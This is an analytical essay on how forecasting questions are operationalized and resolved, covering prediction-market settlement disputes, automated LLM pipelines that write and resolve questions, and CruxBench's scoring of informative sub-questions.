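In 2006, traders lost money on a contract about North Korean missile tests, offered by the exchange Tradesports, because it required official confirmation. *Chris Masse's North Korean contract roundup* (caveatbettor, 2006) reproduced the rules. The contract would pay in full if "North Korea launch a test missile and it leaves North Korean air space" by the end of July 31. It would pay nothing if there was no such launch, or if the missile stayed within that airspace. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source for confirming both the launch and the missile's departure from the airspace.

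North Korea fired seven missiles on July 4. The Department said they had landed in the Sea of Japan but, as a trader complained in a letter to National Review, didn't explicitly say that any had left North Korean airspace. That airspace reaches twelve nautical miles from the coast, so a missile could in principle fall into the sea without leaving it. Few people thought this had happened. A trader in an online discussion quoted a White House spokesman as saying the missiles had flown about 275 miles.

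Tradesports asked the Department for confirmation, but the exchange's spokesman said the Department would not issue a statement because such details were a matter of national security. The exchange refused to accept confirmation from anyone else and settled the contract at zero. Fortnow (2006) explains in *A Predictions Markets Mess* that a contract of this type paid $100 if the event occurred and nothing otherwise. The last trade before the *National Review* letter was at 33.5, weeks after the launch. Midas Oracle reports the exchange's chief executive as saying that Masse, who campaigned against the ruling, lost $10,000.

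Fortnow concluded that such a market no longer predicted whether a launch would occur, only whether the Department would acknowledge it. *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (skirchner, 2006), a post on an economics blog, argued that further launches would not have helped, since the exchange would still have lacked the confirmation it required. The price probably reflected confusion about the terms and guesses about what officials would disclose.

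The rules mixed up two uses of a source. Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, asks whether the contract was about the Department's confirmation or about what the missiles did, with official statements used only to resolve doubt. Under the second reading, other good evidence could have replaced the missing statement. The rules also left a gap between a full payout and a zero. A full payout required the Department itself to confirm that a missile had left the airspace. The Department had not done so, although the letter to National Review pointed out that Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, had said on July 4 that one had left. A zero required that the missiles had stayed inside the airspace. Nobody had shown this, but the exchange took the Department's silence to mean that they had.

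Appealing to the spirit of the contract would not have ended the argument, because traders disagreed about what the spirit was. james (2006), in *north korean contract*, thought the real question was whether North Korea would fire in a way that showed clear aggression toward its neighbors, and that a zero was correct. Another participant replied that the question was simply whether North Korea would test any missiles. Each had supplied their own version of the original question, and the contract's text could not show which was right.

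Tradesports apologized and promised an arbitration committee and a wider range of sources for similar contracts. A 2025 Polymarket contract on the same subject, preserved by Struct, accepts government statements, reports from international bodies such as the United Nations, and reputable international media, and it has no airspace condition. However, it counts only ballistic, cruise and anti-ship missiles, so it would resolve no if the only attack were a barrage of rocket artillery. That would suit someone interested in missile technology but could mislead someone worried about an attack.

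### Disputes over Maduro, Khamenei and a suit

A wider range of sources does not help if a question's title and rules describe different events. According to Quartz, traders bet more than $10.5 million on Polymarket over whether the United States would invade Venezuela, most of it on contracts with a deadline of January 31, 2026. The rules required that the US military "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a consensus of credible sources would determine whether this had happened.

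On January 3, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people, and President Trump said that the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket decided that a mission to capture one man was not an invasion under its rules, and that Trump's remark did not make it one. The price of a "yes" bet on an invasion fell below 5%. One trader complained that "words are redefined at will", and others accused the exchange of changing the bet after the fact.

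The written rule does favor Polymarket, since soldiers who seize a man and leave have not obviously set out to hold territory. But the rule depended on intention, which even Howard's clairvoyant could not infer from the movements of troops and helicopters. Anyone who went by the word "invade" might well have counted a deadly raid on the capital as an invasion. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in a separate Polymarket bet, a trader put $32,000 on Maduro being toppled by the end of January and made more than $400,000 from the same raid. Someone who loosely asked whether the United States would move against Maduro's government could have got a yes from one contract while the price of the other strongly indicated no.

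Kalshi's trouble came from an exception it had written for legal reasons. Its contract was on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's Supreme Leader before March 1, 2026. Strikes on Iran killed Khamenei on February 28, the last day that counted. Under the rules, however, his death could not produce a yes, and the contract would settle at its last traded price. In a statement reproduced by *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets*, Kalshi's chief executive said the exception had been in the published rules from the start and argued that Kalshi, as a federally regulated exchange, must not let people profit directly from war or assassination. The newsletter objected that the title referred only to Khamenei being "out", and that Kalshi had kept promoting the market after the strikes began.

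Kalshi settled at the last traded price, then refunded all fees and any net losses with its own money. Traders still filed a class action for $54 million, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. Polymarket's international site counted Khamenei's death as a yes, and its market closed with much less controversy, according to DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt*. A similar exception for deaths could badly distort the editor's question. If a platform refused to let anyone profit from killings, a writer might exclude murdered reporters from the count. A government that began shooting journalists instead of jailing them would then appear to be becoming less repressive.

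The question that drew the most money was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit, which Polymarket traders disputed in 2025. A member of the community behind UMA, the protocol that settles such disputes, wrote in a Discord post quoted by DL News that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit", not what traders believe. The media had widely reported that it was a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the outcome nevertheless changed from yes to no after nine days of disputes. UMA had already ruled against a similar outfit in May. The market's total volume reached $242 million, and more than 57% of that came in the last six days, after it should have settled. By then it was clear what Zelensky had worn, so the late traders were presumably betting on how UMA would rule.

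### Drift and accepted proxies

A writer can sometimes use a stand-in. Gil considers it fine to settle a question about a presidential election by a combination of credible media reports, because the reports rarely differ from the result. The editor can also accept a much weaker stand-in, such as the jail count, and this is not drift as long as the editor does it knowingly.

Publishing a proxy's rules does not ensure that traders accept it. Tradesports apologized in particular to members who had relied on a "contract intention" without taking in the rules, and Kalshi pointed out that the exception for death had always appeared on the market's page. Both exchanges could fairly enforce the rules they had published, since other traders had relied on them. But a trader can agree to rules without knowing how far they depart from the headline. The exchanges seem to have recognized this. Tradesports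 planned an extra confirmation step before customers could place orders, and Kalshi said it would put such exceptions in the title. Looser wording and a reliable arbiter may work better for an asker who would rather trust someone's judgment than accept any proxy.

A market also has no single asker who can decide whether the question has drifted from what was meant. Some of the people who bought the missile contract may have understood that they were betting on what a press office would say, so for them the question had not drifted.

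### Narrow criteria, broad headlines

Even when the asker has knowingly accepted a proxy, the forecast's meaning can drift later if someone quotes it without its criteria. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are especially prone to this. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, but writers disagree about where to draw the line. One report said Metaculus forecasters expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. When a reader asked how that followed from the question's criteria, the report's writer conceded that it was not explicit in them, but had thought that AGI implied it.

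Metaculus' question about the first general AI system used much more specific tests. It required a single system to assemble a model car, reach set scores on tests of general knowledge and programming, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A companion question on "weakly general" AI used easier tests, including school mathematics and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could pass all of these tests and still be worse than people at many jobs. It could also outperform people at all office work but fail the first question's tests because it couldn't assemble the car. Quoting either question's date as "the forecast for AGI" could therefore place AGI too early or too late.

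A defender of the report could say that forecasters answer the general idea in the title and pay little attention to the fine print. The reader who raised the objection expected forecasters to give the exact criteria quite a lot of weight, and added that anyone who thinks the gap is small needs a separate argument for that. If forecasters read the question differently, the pooled number may not be a forecast for either version. For example, if half of them follow the criteria and say 20%, while the other half follow the title and say 50%, a simple average gives 35%.

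The editor could make the same mistake in her own newspaper, even if she accepted the jail count knowing what it misses. If the forecast is 36% and her headline reads "Forecasters see 36% chance of press crackdown", her readers will think the number also covers forced sales, closures and threats. An accurate headline would be "Forecasters see 36% chance of at least ten journalists in jail on December 1".

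## How models generate resolvable questions, and how well these resolve

People wrote the missile contract and the suit market one at a time, and both still ended in disputes. A program that writes thousands of questions has to avoid the same faults without anyone reading each one. Bosse and colleagues built such a program and published the prompts they gave to the language models, so readers can check what each step does. The program wrote its questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025. All were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, and the team resolved them in January 2026.

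### From seed texts to finished questions

Each question began with a seed, a text that suggests a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds: 2,000 news articles from two projects that collect news worldwide, and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, the models tended to repeat themselves and to propose topics that were too broad or out of touch with current events.

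A web-research agent then wrote proto-questions for each seed. These are drafts that convey the general idea of a question but are not yet precise enough to resolve. The agent needed web access because models without it had invented sources and asked about things that were already settled, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when the operator had already postponed it to 2026. This step produced 14,073 proto-questions, between five and six per seed.

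Another agent refined each proto-question into a full question with a title, a background section and resolution criteria. Its instructions resemble Metaculus' advice to human writers. The agent had to define every important term, give a start date and a time zone, and make sure a source would exist on December 31. For example, it was told not to ask whether AI investment would pass $150 billion "according to a report" by some consultancy, because the consultancy might not publish that number in time.

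The instructions also recommend replacing a vague term with one specific indicator that stands for the larger thing. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Bosse and colleagues point out that "missile" is much easier to define than "war". But the question could resolve no despite a long naval blockade, and it would resolve yes after a single night's exchange that went no further.

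Four more agents, called verifiers, then assessed each refined question.

| Verifier | What it assesses | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether research and good judgment should improve a forecast | "Great", the top of four ratings |
| Ambiguity | Whether reasonable people would agree on the outcome | "Great", the top of four ratings |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the answer | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
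| Forecast | How likely the answer is to be yes | None in the end |

Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Finally, a program grouped similar questions and a language model removed the duplicates. Of the 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained, or about 11%.

### The comparison that the pipeline leaves out

No step in the published prompts checks whether a refined question keeps the meaning of its proto-question. The refining agent's instructions call faithfulness to the original question "desirable" but put quality first. They tell the agent to be willing to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain, ideally so that a reasonable forecast would fall between 30% and 70%.

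The quality, ambiguity and resolvability verifiers receive the refined question's title, background and criteria, and their prompts never mention the proto-question. The ambiguity verifier comes closest to comparing the two questions, since it must check whether a technicality could make the question resolve against its spirit, but it has to infer that spirit from the refined text. If the refining agent had turned a question about a press crackdown into one about jailed journalists, the verifier would check for technicalities in counting journalists, and nothing in the refined text would lead it to consider newspaper sales.

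When the pipeline removes duplicates, a model decides whether two finished questions are "asking the same thing in different ways". The same kind of test could compare a finished question with its proto-question. Bosse and colleagues had little reason to do that, since an agent had also written the proto-questions and no person was asking them. Someone who adapted the pipeline for the newspaper editor would need to add the comparison.

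Some of the finished questions are very narrow so that their answers can be checked. One is whether a main decision of the COP30 climate conference will contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels", so a decision "to phase out fossil fuels" would resolve it no. Another is whether NASA will publish a schedule update on its website announcing that the Artemis II mission will launch after April 2026, which is different from whether the launch will slip. Either might match its proto-question exactly, but a person who cared about climate policy or the mission would probably have wanted a broader question.

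### How often the questions could be settled

Bosse and colleagues hired outside expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The experts accepted 112, or 75.2%. (The paper prints 122, but the three categories would then add up to 159.) They gave 25 questions a "soft reject", meaning the question could resolve but was trivial or uninteresting. The other 12, or 8.1%, got a "hard reject" for being ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

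An expert forecaster also resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes per question on average. Three had to be annulled because the data did not exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the criteria for the other two named sources that did not publish the required figures.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the pipeline's questions need annulment, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is higher than the sample's 3% because they assumed beforehand that every rate was equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one annulled and one sound question to the sample, giving (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%.

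The experts' hard rejects were more than twice as common as annulments. Part of the difference could be chance, since the samples are small, but some difference is also to be expected because an ambiguous question causes trouble only if its wording doesn't cover what actually happens. For example, a question might ask whether ten journalists will be jailed without saying whether house arrest counts. It will still resolve without difficulty if the police lock up two people, or thirty. The annulment rate therefore probably understates how many questions have faulty criteria.

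Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human writers. That conclusion is too strong, because they give no source for the 8%, it lies within their own interval, and the two sets of questions are quite different. The pipeline's questions all had to resolve within eleven weeks and take a person about ten minutes to check, whereas Metaculus also hosts questions that stay open for decades. The questions in Metaculus's tournaments comparing AI systems with professional forecasters are more similar to the pipeline's. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that Metaculus annulled 2 of the 100 questions it gave to professionals in early 2025, though staff had selected those 100 by hand, which may have reduced the number annulled. The program's rate of 3 in 100 is close to that, which suggests that it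 did about as well as people on short, checkable questions.

More skilled forecasters also scored better on the questions. Among the models that Bosse and colleagues tested as forecasters, Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. A forecaster who knew the overall share of yes answers in advance and gave it as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.207.

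In a further experiment on 500 of the questions, an agent split each one into three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro then gave a final probability for the original question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This improvement is slightly uncertain, because it appeared in 94.4% of random resamples and the research on the subquestions took place two days after the main research. The original questions were already precise, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can break down vague ones.

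### Why the automated resolver rarely annuls

Bosse and colleagues resolved all 1,499 questions with three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the answer. The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled only 5. If 3% of the whole set needed annulment, as in the expert's sample, the system should have annulled about 45. It would then have given about 40 questions a yes or no that their criteria could not support.

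In the expert's sample, the system missed two of the three annulments and got two other answers wrong. Four errors in 100 give an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a check of its resolver, which gave the right yes or no 96.9% of the time.

Bosse and colleagues attribute the missing annulments to Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. One question asked whether the US transportation department would list any road-safety grants on certain web pages during the last weeks of 2025. Gemini looked at the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and answered. Opus either determined that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

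Opus made all five annulments, and it was given only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If all three Gemini agents made the same mistake on a question, that question would not go to Opus.

The answer format may also have made it harder for the resolver to annul questions. The published prompt has an answer field that accepts only true or false, so the resolver could give a reason for annulment only in a separate field about weaknesses in the argument. But Bosse and colleagues used slightly different versions of the prompt, and Opus did annul some questions, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

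The same prompt requires the resolver to read the criteria "extremely" literally and to put them above any reasonable interpretation of the question. The accuracy of about 95% therefore measures how often the resolver applies the criteria correctly. If businessmen bought up the newspapers one year, a resolver that correctly answered no to the jail-count question would still count as accurate.

### Proving that nothing happened

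A single good report is usually enough to resolve a question yes, but to resolve it no, the resolver has to establish that no such event took place anywhere the criteria cover. For prominent events, a lack of reports is good evidence. As Bosse and colleagues note, we would certainly hear about a US attack on Greenland. But they also asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to a sanctions list, and there a lack of search results meant little because the answer was in a database. The Gemini agents got that question wrong. Most current agents struggle with pages that load data only after a click or a completed form, and with finding exact values in long PDFs.

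The less visible an event is, the less an agent can conclude from finding no report of it. Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening, and an agent would find a report of it 60% of the time if it did happen. Out of 100 such cases, the agent would find nothing in the 70 where the event didn't happen and in 12 of the 30 where it did. So when the agent finds nothing, there is still a 12/82, or roughly 15%, chance that the event happened. If the agent would find a report 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 0.4%.

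An agent that answers no whenever it finds no reports will still look accurate overall, because about 70% of the questions did resolve no. The editor's question would be particularly hard, because a government that closes newspapers and frightens reporters also reduces the number of published reports about arrests. A more successful crackdown makes a lack of reports weaker evidence for a no, and makes a resolver more likely to return a false one.

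### Questions written backwards from the news

One way around these difficulties is to write questions whose answers are already known. To build the OpenForesight dataset, Chandak and colleagues gave a model news articles about past events and had it write questions that a reader could have asked beforehand. For each article, the model wrote three drafts, each with a question, background, resolution criteria and a short answer copied from the article. A second model then checked whether the article settled the question, whether the question looked forward in time and whether the answer was definite. If several drafts from one article passed, the second model picked the best.

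| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three drafts per article | 744,963 |
| Validity checks | 295,274 |
| Best draft from each article | 157,260 |
| Removal of leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Filter by type of answer | 62,279 |
| Only questions resolving after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

The validity checks removed 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Leaks were the other main problem. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though Chandak and colleagues had instructed the model not to reveal it. The second model rewrote those passages or rejected the question, which eliminated about 90% of the leaks, and a simple text search caught the rest.

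A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. The model did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

Questions made this way should almost always have an outcome. When Chandak and colleagues gave a model the source article, it answered 95% of the training questions correctly. They checked the test questions more strictly, by having a different model search the web for the answers. It found them for 85% of the first 1,000 drafts, and the team discarded the rest as possibly unanswerable. The two figures come from different questions and models, but the 85% is closer to how often someone without the article could resolve a question. The whole training set cost about $2,200, or four cents per question. *QuantSightBench* (2026) adapted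 the method to produce 1,000 questions with numerical answers.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that a question set made with this method contains events chosen after the fact, a weakness that a text search cannot fix. The sample question about Ukraine's next prime minister, for instance, strongly suggests that parliament would confirm someone. Similarly, a model that read about a police raid on a newspaper in country A might generate a question about which newspaper the police would raid, which reveals that there was a raid. If the government left the press alone for a year, few articles would say so, and the model would therefore generate few questions about it. So although the method is useful for training forecasters, it is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a crackdown will happen at all.

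### Templates and borrowed questions

Other developers avoid free-form question writing as much as they can. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, takes its questions from existing sources. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by Metaculus, a program generates half of the questions from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already written the resolution criteria.

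A template is a question with blanks to fill in. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents*, for example, one question asks whether the first estimate of Britain's economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Clean resolution is very likely because the statistics office had announced when it would publish the figure and a fixed rule set the threshold. Bosse and colleagues object that such questions are often trivial or closely related to one another, so a thousand of them provide less evidence about a forecaster than a thousand varied, nontrivial questions would.

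Fixed thresholds also prevent a writer from using the outcome to pick the number. But they aren't based on what the asker cares about. If four journalists are in jail in country A this year, a rule based on the previous year's value would produce the question of whether more than four will be in jail next year, but the editor would not call a fifth arrest a crackdown.

Agents wrote 254 of the 287 questions in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents*, some from templates and some about one-off events in the news. The other 33 came from Polymarket. The agents originally produced 292 candidates, of which the developers discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved, so about 13% were lost before release, compared with 89% for Bosse and colleagues. Better models may explain some of the difference, since the newer questions date from 2026. But templates also make questions easier to write, and the review was probably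 less strict, because the reviewing agent had no web access and came from the same model family as the writers.

The developers also looked for Polymarket contracts on the same events as the agents' questions and found 21 matches. Only 2 had the same terms. The other 19 differed in the source that settled them or in what would happen if the event were postponed. Most of these differences would probably never affect an answer. But even for events specific enough to match by keyword search, the agents and the market's writers nearly always chose different rules. A term like "crackdown" leaves far more room for such differences.

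### Other pipelines from 2026

Several other systems appeared during 2026, and their developers mostly describe checks on whether a question can be settled. *WorldReasoner* (2026) generates questions from groups of news articles and scores them for clarity, measurability, answerability and whether their dates make sense. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a system that collects calendars, feeds and developing news, looks for events whose outcomes will soon be observable, and publishes at most two questions about each. It also favors subjects and sources that have produced few questions so far. The resulting set is varied, but it includes no questions about events without a scheduled or observable outcome.

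FutureSearch has continued to build its own question sets. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used 1,417 already resolved questions and a fixed collection of 15 million documents for research. They could detect differences between forecasters as small as 0.004 in Brier score. The next edition had 2,386 questions, including 371 with numerical answers, on the leaderboard that FutureSearch (2026) published for June to August.

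Metaculus now runs a series of contests called MiniBench in which programs both write and resolve the questions. Each contest lasts two weeks and has about 60 questions. In its announcement for the summer season, Metaculus (2026) expected the results to be "slightly noisier" because of the automation. Metaculus also acknowledges on its *MiniBench* page that the faster pace somewhat reduces question quality. The announcement gives no annulment rate, so MiniBench can't be compared directly with the FutureSearch pipeline. However, Metaculus trusts the automated questions with much less prize money. MiniBench pays out $1,000 per contest, while the main tournament for AI systems, with $50,000 in prizes, still relies on questions that people write and select.

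### Four chatbots and the war in Ukraine

Ryan Adler, a professional question writer, came to a much less favorable conclusion about language models. Adler leads the question team at Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, from late 2025, Adler (2025) described giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt asking for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine.

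Adler found serious faults in the questions from all four:

- ChatGPT favored questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto anything in the Security Council.
- Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures and troop positions would be available, and gave inconsistent rules about which sources counted.
- Claude set a threshold of 50% for changes to American and European sanctions without explaining how to measure the current level.
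- Grok also overestimated what information would be available, and it often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

Some of these faults, such as missing casualty data and an undefined baseline, can make a question impossible to settle. A question about a Security Council resolution that Russia is bound to veto would be easy to resolve as no, but nobody would learn much from the forecast. The experts whom Bosse and colleagues hired would have given it a soft reject.

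The test is weak evidence of how often models fail. Adler used a single prompt and does not report the model versions, how many questions they wrote, or how many were faulty. The test also did not compare the models' questions with ones written by people, and the person judging the results discloses that he writes such questions for a living. FutureSearch has the opposite interest, since it builds and sells automated forecasting tools. Both sets of questions came from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Adler expected the models to improve.

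The two findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Adler judged what chatbots wrote in response to a prompt, while Bosse and colleagues measured the 11% of questions that survived a long series of checks. Several of those checks address the faults Adler describes. For example, the resolvability verifier has to visit the source and find the current value, which would probably have exposed the missing sanctions baseline. Chandak and colleagues also threw out 60% of their first drafts at the validity stage. Models in 2025 seem to have written many bad questions, most of which other models could remove.

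### What filtering selects for

Bosse and colleagues rely on the idea that checking a question is easier than writing a good one. This is plausible for the properties they checked, since an agent can open a web page and see whether a figure is there. The agent can also reject nine drafts out of ten without harm, because a test of forecasters can use any good question.

The editor has only one question, so a program working for her can't move on to another subject. It could write many operationalizations of her question and keep those that pass the filters. But if the filters check only whether a question will resolve cleanly, they may favor narrow versions. Suppose the program writes 40 versions, of which 20 cover most of what she means by a crackdown and 20 cover only a small part that is easy to look up. If 20% of the broad versions and 60% of the narrow ones pass, 4 broad and 12 narrow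 versions remain. Even with every filter working correctly, the share of broad versions falls from a half to a quarter.

Annulment rates would not reveal this problem, and could even favor the question that misleads the editor more often. Suppose a broad version of her question is annulled in 8 futures out of 100 and gives her own answer in 92% of the rest, so that it misleads her in about 7. The jail count might be annulled in only 1 future out of 100, but with a faithfulness of 84% it would mislead her in about 16 of the others.

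## Whether the answer to the precise question informs about the vague one

The jail count would give the editor the wrong answer in 16 futures out of 100, but she would still learn a lot from it about whether there had been a crackdown. A question can be useful in this way even if it means something quite different from the original. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer should change one's belief about a larger question. For example, if the president of country A appoints the head of the security service as interior minister in March, the editor has reason to worry about her reporters, although an appointment is not a crackdown. A crux is harmful only when someone mistakes its answer for the answer to the original question.

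### Value of information

Entropy, measured in bits, expresses uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as a number. For a probability x it is:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is the amount by which its answer would reduce this entropy on average. Dai and colleagues write it as:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

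Here p is the current probability of a yes to the larger question, and q is the probability that the crux resolves yes. The larger question's probability becomes p₁ if the crux resolves yes and p₀ if it resolves no.

The editor initially gives a crackdown a 40% chance, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The jail count resolves yes in 36 futures out of 100, and 30 of those are crackdowns, so a yes raises her probability to 83% and leaves 0.65 bits. The other 64 futures include 10 crackdowns, so a no lowers her probability to 16% and leaves 0.63 bits. On average she has 0.36 × 0.65 + 0.64 × 0.63, or about 0.63 bits left. The jail count therefore removes an average of 0.97 − 0.63 = 0.34 bits, or 35% of her uncertainty.

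VOI and faithfulness can differ greatly. In the table, the security chief has a 25% chance of being appointed. The appointment would raise the probability of a crackdown to 70%, and no appointment would lower it to 30%.

| Question | Faithfulness | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least ten journalists be in jail? | 84% | 0.34 bits |
| Will fewer than ten journalists be in jail? | 16% | 0.34 bits |
| A question that always resolves no | 60% | 0 bits |
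| Will the security chief become interior minister by March 31? | 70% | 0.09 bits |

Reversing the jail count question makes it a terrible stand-in for the editor's question but doesn't change what she learns from it. The question that always resolves "no" matches the answer to hers more often than not, but she learns nothing from it. She would learn less from the appointment than from the jail count, but she would know about it in March, when she could still move her reporters.

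The measure also depends on how likely each answer is. Suppose a military coup would make a crackdown certain but has only a 1% chance of happening. Asking about the coup is worth just 0.013 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be no, and a no would barely change her mind.

### How CruxBench scores a crux

In September 2026, Dai and colleagues released CruxBench, which tests whether language models can find questions with a high VOI. They started with 108,101 Polymarket markets and kept 293 that had resolved, been open for at least 60 days and attracted a reasonable amount of trading. None concerned sports, cryptocurrency or the weather. For each market, they chose a random window of up to 30 days in which the outcome was still uncertain.

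Eight models then wrote one crux per market, and each crux had to resolve within the window. The models could not search the web, but they received up to ten news articles from before the window opened. Their instructions forbade repeating the market's question with an earlier deadline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether and when each crux had resolved, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the times. The score depends on how far the market's average price moved from the 24 hours before the crux resolved to the 24 hours after.

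The VOI of a single crux can't be observed this way. The formula needs the market's probability after a yes and after a no, but only one of the two happens. It also needs q, and most cruxes have no market of their own to supply it. Dai and colleagues therefore estimate the average VOI of all the cruxes a model wrote. For each price move from p to p′, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

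KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The KL is zero if the price stays the same, and it grows with the size of the move in either direction. In the jail count example, a yes would move the editor from 40% to 83%, which gives a KL of 0.574 bits, and a no would move her to 16%, which gives 0.203 bits. The expected KL is 0.36 × 0.574 + 0.64 × 0.203, or 0.34 bits, which equals the VOI. This holds for any crux as long as today's probability equals the average of the possible later ones. Over many cruxes, the average KL therefore approaches the average VOI, even though each crux contributes only the move that happened.

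The fall in entropy after each move would also give the right average, but it can give odd results in single cases. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, entropy rises, so the scandal scores −0.53 bits even though it was obviously informative. With KL divergence, it scores 0.74 bits. KL also tends to vary less from sample to sample when price moves are small, as most are.

### What the models achieved

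The models could write cruxes that resolved, but few of those cruxes were informative.

| Model | Average score (bits) | Resolvable cruxes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 93.9% |
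| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | – |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | – |

Only the top three did significantly better than picking a random moment. The hindsight figure comes from finding each market's largest move after the fact. No model could reach it, since some of those moves were noise or complete surprises, but the best model captured only an eighth of it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, wrote resolvable cruxes slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had the lowest score. A pipeline that checks only whether questions resolve would therefore have rated the two about equally. Across only eight models, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of general ability that combines more than 50 other benchmarks. The ranking changed when Dai and colleagues used the fall in entropy instead of KL. Opus 4.6 remained first, but GPT-5.4 fell to sixth and GPT-3.5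 Turbo rose to fourth.

The answers to the cruxes were also only weakly related to how the markets resolved. Across all eight models, cruxes resolved yes for 32.4% of the markets that resolved yes and 29.5% of those that resolved no, a three-point difference that chance could easily explain. The difference was larger for each of the top three models, at 11 or 12 points, but not clearly above zero for any one of them.

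In a further test, three other models forecast the same markets after seeing a crux and its eventual answer, which no real forecaster could have had in advance. With cruxes from Opus 4.6, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less. Dai and colleagues read its high-scoring cruxes and found that many were about public announcements and statements of intent rather than actions. Such announcements can move a market without being good evidence of what will happen.

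The benchmark needs markets that have already resolved, so it couldn't include models recent enough to have learned the outcomes in training. Stronger models have come out since, and the correlation with ability suggests they would do better.

### Similar wording, different question

Models often proposed similar cruxes for the same market. Dai and colleagues scored the similarity of the texts on a scale where 1 means practically the same content, and cruxes for the same market averaged 0.75. But among pairs that scored at least 0.8 and in which both cruxes contained a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. They also report that 24% of closely similar pairs resolved in opposite ways. They seem to apply this figure to the pairs with thresholds, but their chart sorts all pairs by similarity, so the 24% probably covers all closely similar pairs, with or without numbers.

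One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The two questions had a text similarity of 0.924. When police announced two arrests on October 25, the market rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

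The gap is large partly because the charges came second, and the score measures only what each answer adds to the ones before it. Someone who had heard no news would have learned nearly as much from the charges as from the arrests. Changing the wording from arrests to charges could still matter to the editor. If a government detained forty reporters for a week each and charged none of them, the answer would be yes on arrests and no on charges, and she would probably call it a crackdown.

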